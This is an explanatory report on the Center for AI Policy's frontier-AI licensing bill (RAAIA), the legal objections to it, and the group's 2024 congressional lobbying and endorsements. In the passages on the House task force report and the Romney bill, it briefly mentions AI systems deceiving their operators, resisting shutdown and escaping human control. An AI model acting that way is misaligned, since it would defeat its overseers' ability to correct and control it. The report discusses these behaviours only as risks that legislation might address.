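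Events in 2026 also gave both sides evidence about presidential power. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called the administration's use of export controls against Anthropic unprecedented and an implicit threat to other developers. Mowshowitz was right that a government would improvise. But critics can reasonably ask why Congress should give more power to officials who might use it to punish a company. A new statute would restrain those officials only if it also stopped them from improvising.

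Later proposals limit emergency powers more tightly. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would be short and each apply to a single developer, which would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too urgent. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes an emergency authority for threats that existing standards do not cover, with prompt court review. RAAIA's one-year, industry-wide moratorium looks excessive by comparison. A shorter first period, which the President could renew on new evidence, would have answered much of the criticism and still allowed a fast response.

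### Rules that Congress and the courts could not easily undo

Chilson called RAAIA the "most authoritarian piece of tech legislation" of his policy career. He objected most to a few paragraphs on rulemaking, which he thought would let the agency avoid checks by Congress and the courts. Mowshowitz had relied on a summary of that part of the bill by Google's Gemini, so he went back and read the text itself. Green-Lowe's letter to Reason did not discuss these paragraphs.

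The first concerned the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets Congress cancel an agency's rule and requires a 60-day wait before major rules take effect. Under RAAIA, the Administrator could have skipped the wait when necessary to reduce or contain a major security risk. Congress could still have cancelled the rule afterwards, so Chilson's description of this as an attempt to exempt the Administrator from the Act is too strong. The President can already waive the wait in an emergency, and RAAIA would have given a similar power to the head of an agency.

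CAIP had good reason to worry about speed. According to Mark and Scher, an important rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days open for public comment, and up to 90 days in a second review. With the 60-day wait, the total can reach 300 days, not counting the time needed to write the rule and answer the comments. Skipping the wait would have saved only a fifth of those 300 days.

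The bill's next paragraph is much harder to defend. When Congress cancels a rule, the agency may not reissue it in "substantially the same" form without new legislation. RAAIA would have treated a rule as different if at least one important threshold or consequence had changed by 20 percent. If Congress cancelled a rule that applied from 10^24 FLOP, for example, the Administrator could have reissued it at 1.2 × 10^24 and put it into effect at once. Mowshowitz agreed with Chilson on this provision, calling it "shenanigans" and wanting to delete it. He suggested that agencies instead flag any rule that might resemble a cancelled one, so that Congress could quickly reject it again or change its mind.

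RAAIA would also have limited judges' power to review rules. If FAISA made a definition or scoring criterion stricter, a court could not have weakened or overturned the change without "clear and convincing evidence" that removing it would pose no major security risk or that the Administrator had exceeded their authority. Courts normally strike down rules that are arbitrary or that ignore an important part of the problem. Under RAAIA, a company challenging one of these changes could not have won just by showing that it was arbitrary. Mowshowitz first thought a judge would laugh at this provision. On reflection, he still disliked it but thought it was narrow enough that courts could strike down a rule that went too far.

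The severability clause set out what should happen if a court found part of the Act unconstitutional. It instructed courts to reduce security risks only as far as the Constitution permitted, so Matthew Mittelsteadt, a technology policy researcher, was wrong to say it almost literally meant that "AI is too scary to follow the constitution". The clause also called for judges to amend an invalid provision if striking it out would leave the Act ineffective. Mowshowitz liked this idea, though he thought the wording might need work and acknowledged that American law does not normally allow it. Judges would probably have ignored the request, because they generally regard rewriting statutes as a job for Congress.

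### Delegation after Chevron

Chilson also objected to a clause on the "major questions doctrine", under which courts require clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a plan to move electricity generation away from coal. RAAIA declared that Congress meant to give FAISA authority to use all the methods in the bill, and told courts to interpret the Act broadly. Mowshowitz was uncomfortable with the language but doubted that Congress could keep up with AI by passing a new law for every development.

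This clause was sounder than its critics claimed. Mark and Scher are certain that AI licensing would raise a major question, and they advise Congress to grant licensing authority explicitly. RAAIA did so and described the permits in detail.

On 28 June 2024, less than three months after CAIP launched the bill, the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* made clear drafting even more important. For 40 years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. Now they must decide for themselves what the law means. CAIP said the same day that Congress would need to delegate authority expressly to a "technically literate AI safety regulator".

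CAIP was right about that, but the ruling also exposed weaknesses in its draft. Judges would ultimately have decided what counted as "very near the frontier" or as a new "feature" of a model, unless the bill clearly left that decision to FAISA. An instruction to read the Act broadly would not have settled this. Congress must also give an agency an intelligible standard to follow. The part of the bill most vulnerable to challenge on that requirement was the extremely high-concern tier, which it left FAISA to define.

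### Is a licence for AI a prior restraint?

Duffield argued that RAAIA was unconstitutional because it created a system of prior restraint, in which the government would block speech in advance instead of punishing unlawful speech afterwards. American courts are very suspicious of prior restraint. The objection works only if training or releasing a model counts as speech, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software does.

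Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss with each other, and text that people produce with language models. They think it probably does not protect model weights, because weights instruct a machine and people cannot read them as ideas. On this view, RAAIA's permit requirement for weights was less vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than its permit requirement for training.

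Even if the First Amendment applies, licensing can be lawful. Mark and Scher treat it as an "administrative" prior restraint, which courts allow if it comes with four safeguards. RAAIA had some of them:

| Safeguard | What RAAIA provided | Met? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear standards | Published criteria, but no passing score, and room to judge an applicant's reputation | Doubtful |
| A prompt decision | 60 days, with allowance for delay if FAISA lacked capacity | Partly |
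| Review by a court | An appeal board, then the courts | Yes |
| Government must justify a refusal | Applicants had to supply evidence of safety | Probably not |

A licensing scheme does not need the safeguards if it regulates the time, place or manner of speech without regard to its content. FAISA could have argued that it was testing what models could do, whatever opinions they expressed. But a test of whether a model will explain how to build a bioweapon is partly a test of the content of its output. A court that saw it that way would apply strict scrutiny, which would require the government to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

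Mark and Scher think the government could meet that test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Preventing AI-assisted bioweapons is a similar aim. Mark and Scher warn that some judges may find loss of control over AI too abstract. That would have been awkward for CAIP, because loss of control was one of its main reasons for writing the bill.

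To ban publication outright, the government must meet a harder test and show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Mark and Scher warn that a moratorium on AI development could come close to such a ban. RAAIA's general moratorium and its near-ban on extremely high-concern systems were therefore more vulnerable than its ordinary permits. A court could well have struck down parts of the scheme, but Duffield went too far in calling all of it "abjectly unconstitutional". The permits would have been much easier to defend if the bill had set a passing score and a firm deadline, and had required FAISA to justify each refusal.

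## Lobbying Congress in an election year

When CAIP launched RAAIA in April 2024, the election was seven months away and the bill had no sponsor. CAIP spent the rest of the year getting congressional staff used to the idea of binding AI law. By summer it was also asking Congress for much less than its own bill contained.

### How CAIP reached staff

Most of the lobbying took place in half-hour meetings with the aides who handled AI for a legislator or committee. Green-Lowe said that CAIP met most of the people with this job about once a quarter, but the group's own totals suggest that it reached fewer. It had held about 80 meetings by the launch and 406 by May 2025, or roughly 75 a quarter. Congress has 535 members and, by Green-Lowe's count, about 250 committees and subcommittees. CAIP could have met only a minority of these offices each quarter, presumably the ones most interested in AI.

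Many aides had never heard that AI might cause a catastrophe. Green-Lowe found that aides met talk of banning or pausing superintelligence research with "blank stares" and soon ended the meeting, but that proposing mandatory security audits got CAIP invited back to see more senior staff. Aides also wanted to know what other groups thought of a proposal, because most offices support only bills that seem likely to pass. CAIP therefore kept in touch with industry, open-source developers, AI ethics advocates and copyright holders such as the record companies. At times CAIP had nobody assigned to this work, and Green-Lowe said it lost credibility when offices asked whom it represented.

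CAIP held happy hours and panel briefings on subjects Congress already followed, to meet aides who did not know the group. CAIP's *Events* page lists 2024 briefings on Biden's executive order, elections, privacy, education and music. The organisers chose speakers who were likely to disagree. For the education briefing, they invited a prize-winning teacher, a director of an education start-up, a software trade association's AI policy manager and a think-tank researcher.

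The privacy briefing took place on 26 June, with Green-Lowe as moderator. According to Center for AI Policy's *June 2024 Hill Briefing on AI and Privacy* (2024), the speakers were:

- Ben Swartz, a senior technology adviser at the Federal Trade Commission
- Brandon Pugh, who directed cybersecurity policy at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank
- Maneesha Mithal, a partner in the privacy practice of the law firm Wilson Sonsini
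- Mark MacCarthy, who taught at Georgetown University and was a fellow at the Brookings Institution

They discussed the American Privacy Rights Act, a proposed national law on how companies may collect and use personal data. The subject had little to do with bioweapons or runaway AI. Green-Lowe said the briefings were mainly a way to meet new staff, though he also thought that looking closely at almost any use of AI brings up some of its dangers. CAIP's eight congressional briefings over two years reached just over 150 staffers, or about 20 each. That is a respectable number of introductions for a small group, but staffers who came to hear about music royalties did not necessarily become more open to licensing frontier models.

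### The Senate roadmap

On 15 May 2024, five weeks after CAIP launched its bill, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young published a "roadmap" for AI policy. They had hosted nine closed-door forums with more than 150 experts the previous autumn. Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* reported that the 31-page document proposed spending at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI. On most other matters, including who should be liable for harm, the senators asked committees to consider legislation. They offered no draft bill and did not mention the risk of extinction.

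CAIP replied the next day with *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024), a statement in which Green-Lowe complained that "the roadmap has no destination". He said that Senate leaders had not produced any draft legislation after a year of listening sessions, and cited RAAIA as an example of what they could have written.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024), another Washington advocacy group, called the same document "an impressive achievement". The group had been campaigning for several of the measures in it, including full funding for AI work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, and had helped lead a letter on that funding from more than 90 organisations, companies and universities.

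CAIP assumed that major legislation needs a push from party leaders, so a leader who spends a year on a subject and produces no bill has wasted the year. Americans for Responsible Innovation assumed that committees and budget writers build up policy in pieces, and that a list endorsed by the leadership helps each piece along. Schumer shared Americans for Responsible Innovation's view. In Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*, he said "It's the committees that do the legislating" and hoped for new laws by the end of the year. That same day, the Senate Rules Committee was already working on three bills about AI in elections. CAIP's complaint was fair for frontier AI, but committees had draft laws on other AI subjects.

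Rumman Chowdhury, then a US science envoy, told Roll Call that Schumer's group of four senators was unlikely to have been able to advance specific legislation in an election year. CAIP blamed the senators for an omission they might not have been able to avoid.

Other groups shared CAIP's disappointment. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected 20 reactions, and most of those from civil society groups were hostile. These groups were mainly concerned with discrimination, surveillance and corporate power, but some of their demands overlapped with CAIP's. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, wanted developers to show that products were safe before releasing them, the basic idea behind RAAIA's permits. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, praised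 the senators for not proposing a single federal agency for AI, which CAIP's bill would have created.

### Smaller requests

On 24 July the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) published *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024), explaining that the party conventions, the election and a shortened session made major legislation harder to pass. The plan therefore made three short proposals, none involving a licence, that CAIP hoped both parties could accept: stronger cybersecurity standards for AI, emergency planning for current and future AI threats, and better protection for whistleblowers, possibly with payment for those who revealed a risk.

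CAIP also backed bills written by others. The Senate Commerce Committee approved ten AI bills on 31 July, and Center for AI Policy's *Four Bills Advance to Ensure Commonsense AI Governance and Innovation* (2024) praised four of them. The House Science Committee approved nine more on 11 September, all by voice vote. Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Welcomes Useful AI Bills From House SS&T Committee* (2024) supported six of those, two of them strongly. The table shows the four Senate bills CAIP praised and the two House bills it strongly supported.

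| Bill | Main provision | New duty for companies? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Standards, evaluation tools and testbeds for biological, cyber and nuclear threats | No |
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act | Companies certify transparency and security measures for the highest-impact uses of AI | Yes |
| CREATE AI Act | Computing resources for researchers | No |
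| VET AI Act | Voluntary certification for outside evaluators of AI | No |
| AI Advancement and Reliability Act | A federal centre for measuring AI safety | No |
| Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act | Standards for screening orders of synthetic DNA | No |

CAIP saw these bills as a first step. It argued, for example, that the new measurement centre would produce better safety tests, which would remove a common objection to compulsory audits. It wanted Congress to pass the bills in 2024 and turn to more ambitious ones in 2025.

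Voluntary measures can also take the place of binding ones. Frank Lucas, the House Science Committee's chairman, presented its nine bills as a way to advance AI "without burdensome or unnecessary regulations", according to the committee's *Science Committee Passes Nine Bills to Support the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence*. A legislator who agreed with him could vote for all nine and conclude that Congress had done enough. Green-Lowe complained in 2025 that most AI bills in Congress dealt with export controls, subsidies or voluntary standards that companies could ignore.

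CAIP most clearly filled a gap with its work on the DNA bill. CAIP and the House committee called it the Nucleic Acid Screening for Biosecurity Act, and Green-Lowe later shortened this to the Nucleic Acid Screening Act. Representatives Yadira Caraveo and Rich McCormick introduced it under its official title, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2024). "Standards" describes the bill better, because it would not have required any company to screen its customers. NIST would have studied screening methods and brought together companies, universities and others to agree on best practices. The bill would have set aside $5 million a year for this from 2025 to 2029, out of money already authorised for the agency.

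CAIP was worried that a terrorist could use AI to design a dangerous sequence and then order the DNA by post. Green-Lowe said CAIP was the only organisation listed as endorsing the bill, and he thought that when other groups stay silent, legislators conclude that experts do not care about a risk. That is a good reason to endorse a neglected bill, but CAIP's support was probably not decisive here, because the committee approved the bill by voice vote along with eight others.

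Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) called the Senate bills' chance of passing in an election year "very slim", although Schumer had mentioned openings in September and December. In a letter that CAIP organised on 22 November, twelve organisations asked congressional leaders to pass the bills that committees had already approved (Center for AI Policy, *Coalition Urges Congress to Pass Responsible AI Legislation Before Year End*). None of the six bills in the table became law before the Congress ended.

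Senators reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in February 2026, according to the Office of Senator John Hickenlooper's *Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Senators Reintroduce Bill to Accelerate AI Innovation, Strengthen U.S. Leadership* (2026). The House passed a new version of the DNA bill in July 2026, a year after CAIP stopped most of its work. The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation* still describes the bill's standards as voluntary.

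CAIP also sent comments to federal agencies. In February it commented on export controls for AI hardware to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office. It lists a September comment on NIST's draft guidelines for preventing the misuse of powerful models. In October it wrote to the bureau again to support a proposal to make developers report on advanced models and large computing clusters, and urged Congress to authorise the requirement explicitly. That was good advice, because the proposal grew out of Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked three months later. Green-Lowe counted 13 such filings by May 2025 but named no rule that had changed because of them.

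### The election

CAIP tried to get candidates to talk about AI. In June it complained that the presidential debate had ignored the subject, and in September it called the presidential candidates "disappointingly quiet". CAIP's *Campaign AI Scorecard* (2024) rated both presidential tickets and 26 Senate candidates on what their websites said about AI. A candidate got a red light for not mentioning AI, yellow for mentioning it and green for making at least one specific proposal. The ratings did not depend on the merits of a proposal, so even a promise to abolish every AI safety rule would have earned a green light.

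The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) asked candidates in selected races about AI safety policy in a separate questionnaire. On 30 October, six days before the election, it used the replies to endorse one candidate from each party (Center for AI Policy, 2024). Caroline Gleich, a Democrat, was running for the US Senate seat in Utah that Mitt Romney was giving up. Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, had told CAIP that minimum cybersecurity rules could include compulsory encryption standards and regular audits. Gleich lost. Kean won with 51.8 percent of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *New Jersey's 7th Congressional District election, 2024*. The endorsements probably did not affect either result, because CAIP was little known and made them in the last week of the campaign.

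CAIP points instead to what Kean did afterwards. On 11 December he wrote to the heads of major AI companies to ask how they were keeping their voluntary security commitments. Green-Lowe said the letter echoed some of the language in CAIP's questionnaire. Kean may have taken some of his wording from the questionnaire, but he probably did not need CAIP to interest him in the subject. His office's *Kean Urges AI Companies to Tackle Security Risks Amid Rising Threats* (2024) shows he was mainly concerned about China obtaining American technology, through routes including leaked trade secrets and Meta's open models. He had raised Chinese theft of intellectual property in his reply to CAIP, before it endorsed him.

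Two days after Trump's victory, CAIP published *The AI Safety Landscape Under a New Donald Trump Administration* (2024). CAIP expected Trump to repeal Biden's order and focus on competition with China, and it expected technology investors who opposed regulation to gain influence. It also expected states and other countries to regulate more as Washington did less. CAIP thought Elon Musk might be an exception among Trump's allies because he had supported California's SB 1047. In December it said it looked forward to working with David Sacks, Trump's choice to oversee AI policy, and with two other technology appointees. CAIP revised the bill in 2025 partly to make it more acceptable to Republicans.

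### The House report and the Romney bill

The House had its own AI task force, with 12 members from each party, according to DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu led it. It published a 273-page report on 17 December, and CAIP responded the same day with *CAIP Commends the Release of the Bipartisan AI Task Force’s Landmark Report* (2024).

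The statement was much friendlier than the one on the Senate roadmap. CAIP thanked Obernolte and Lieu and listed eight recommendations it supported, including more work on AI standards at NIST and human control over nuclear weapons. It then expressed "serious reservations", noting that the task force had used the word "catastrophic" once, in a footnote, and had not discussed AI agents escaping human control. CAIP repeated its call for a new federal agency.

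In May 2025 Green-Lowe said that the Senate and House reports were full of generic discussion, and that the words "existential" and "alignment" appeared only in two footnotes that dismissed existential risk as lacking rigorous evidence. CAIP had made much the same criticism of the House report the previous December, but more politely. It had a practical reason to be polite, since it had endorsed one of Obernolte's bills that autumn and needed to keep talking to his office. Obernolte and Lieu have since sponsored two of the main frontier AI bills of 2026, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.

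On 19 December, Romney and four other senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. Of the bills that CAIP endorsed that year, it was the most similar to RAAIA. It would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department and covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about 16 times the estimated number used to train Llama 3 70B. Before releasing such a model, a developer would have had to test it and send the office the results. The office would then have had up to 90 days to review the model, and could have prohibited its release if the safeguards were too weak. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing would have had to check the identity of foreign customers.

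The office could have blocked a model only over chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. The bill barred it from requiring tests for anything else, so a developer would not have had to check whether a model might deceive its operators or resist being shut down. The office would have studied "unforeseen challenges" every two years, but it could only have reported them to Congress. It would have reviewed models just before release, but a dangerous model can escape or be stolen earlier than that. RAAIA would have required a permit before training.

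CAIP praised the bill warmly in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024). It liked the fines of up to $1 million a day and the presumption that models would be approved, which it considered business-friendly. The statement did not mention that the bill lacked protection against loss of control, though Green-Lowe pointed this out the following year. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had disagreed with CAIP about the roadmap, was just as enthusiastic. In *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, the group's president, Brad Carson, called the bill "a major step forward". But the session was almost over and Romney was retiring, so the bill died within weeks.

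### Evidence of influence

By May 2025, CAIP counted 406 congressional meetings, 20 events and 46 media appearances since its founding. These totals therefore overstate what it did in 2024. They are also little evidence of whether anyone in Congress acted differently as a result.

The best evidence that CAIP influenced legislation is Green-Lowe's statement that three congressional offices accepted its edits to their draft bills. He said such edits could, for example, strengthen a safety office, protect its officials' financial independence or give new powers to an agency able to use them. He described the legislators as fairly senior and influential on AI, but said that naming them would break Washington's norms. This is a normal reason for discretion, but it prevents outsiders from comparing the drafts or judging how much the changes mattered. None of the three bills passed.

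The Center for AI Policy's *Bill Endorsements* page lists seven bills whose sponsors published CAIP's support, six of them from before 2025. When Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act in May 2024, the press release from the Office of Senator Warner (2024) quoted Green-Lowe alongside the head of a large technology trade association. At least some offices, then, thought CAIP's name would help their bills. A former CAIP staff member cites research suggesting that endorsements attract co-sponsors, which improves a bill's chances.

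If Green-Lowe was right about the moderate bills, CAIP probably made little difference to them. He thought they already had broad support and would probably pass once Congress turned to AI, that CAIP could do little to speed them up, and that groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation were better placed to promote them. CAIP's special contribution was supposed to be its case for mandatory rules, but no member of Congress sponsored its bill.

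CAIP's failure to get a frontier safety law passed is weaker evidence against it than it looks, because Congress passed very little in 2023 and 2024 and better-connected groups did not get such a law either. Green-Lowe wanted CAIP judged on whether congressional staff would call it after an AI disaster. He said that legislative directors and committee lawyers already asked for its advice routinely, which would be a good sign, but he is the only source for this. The former staff member, who believed in the work and regretted the closure, wrote of CAIP's impact that "we don't really know".
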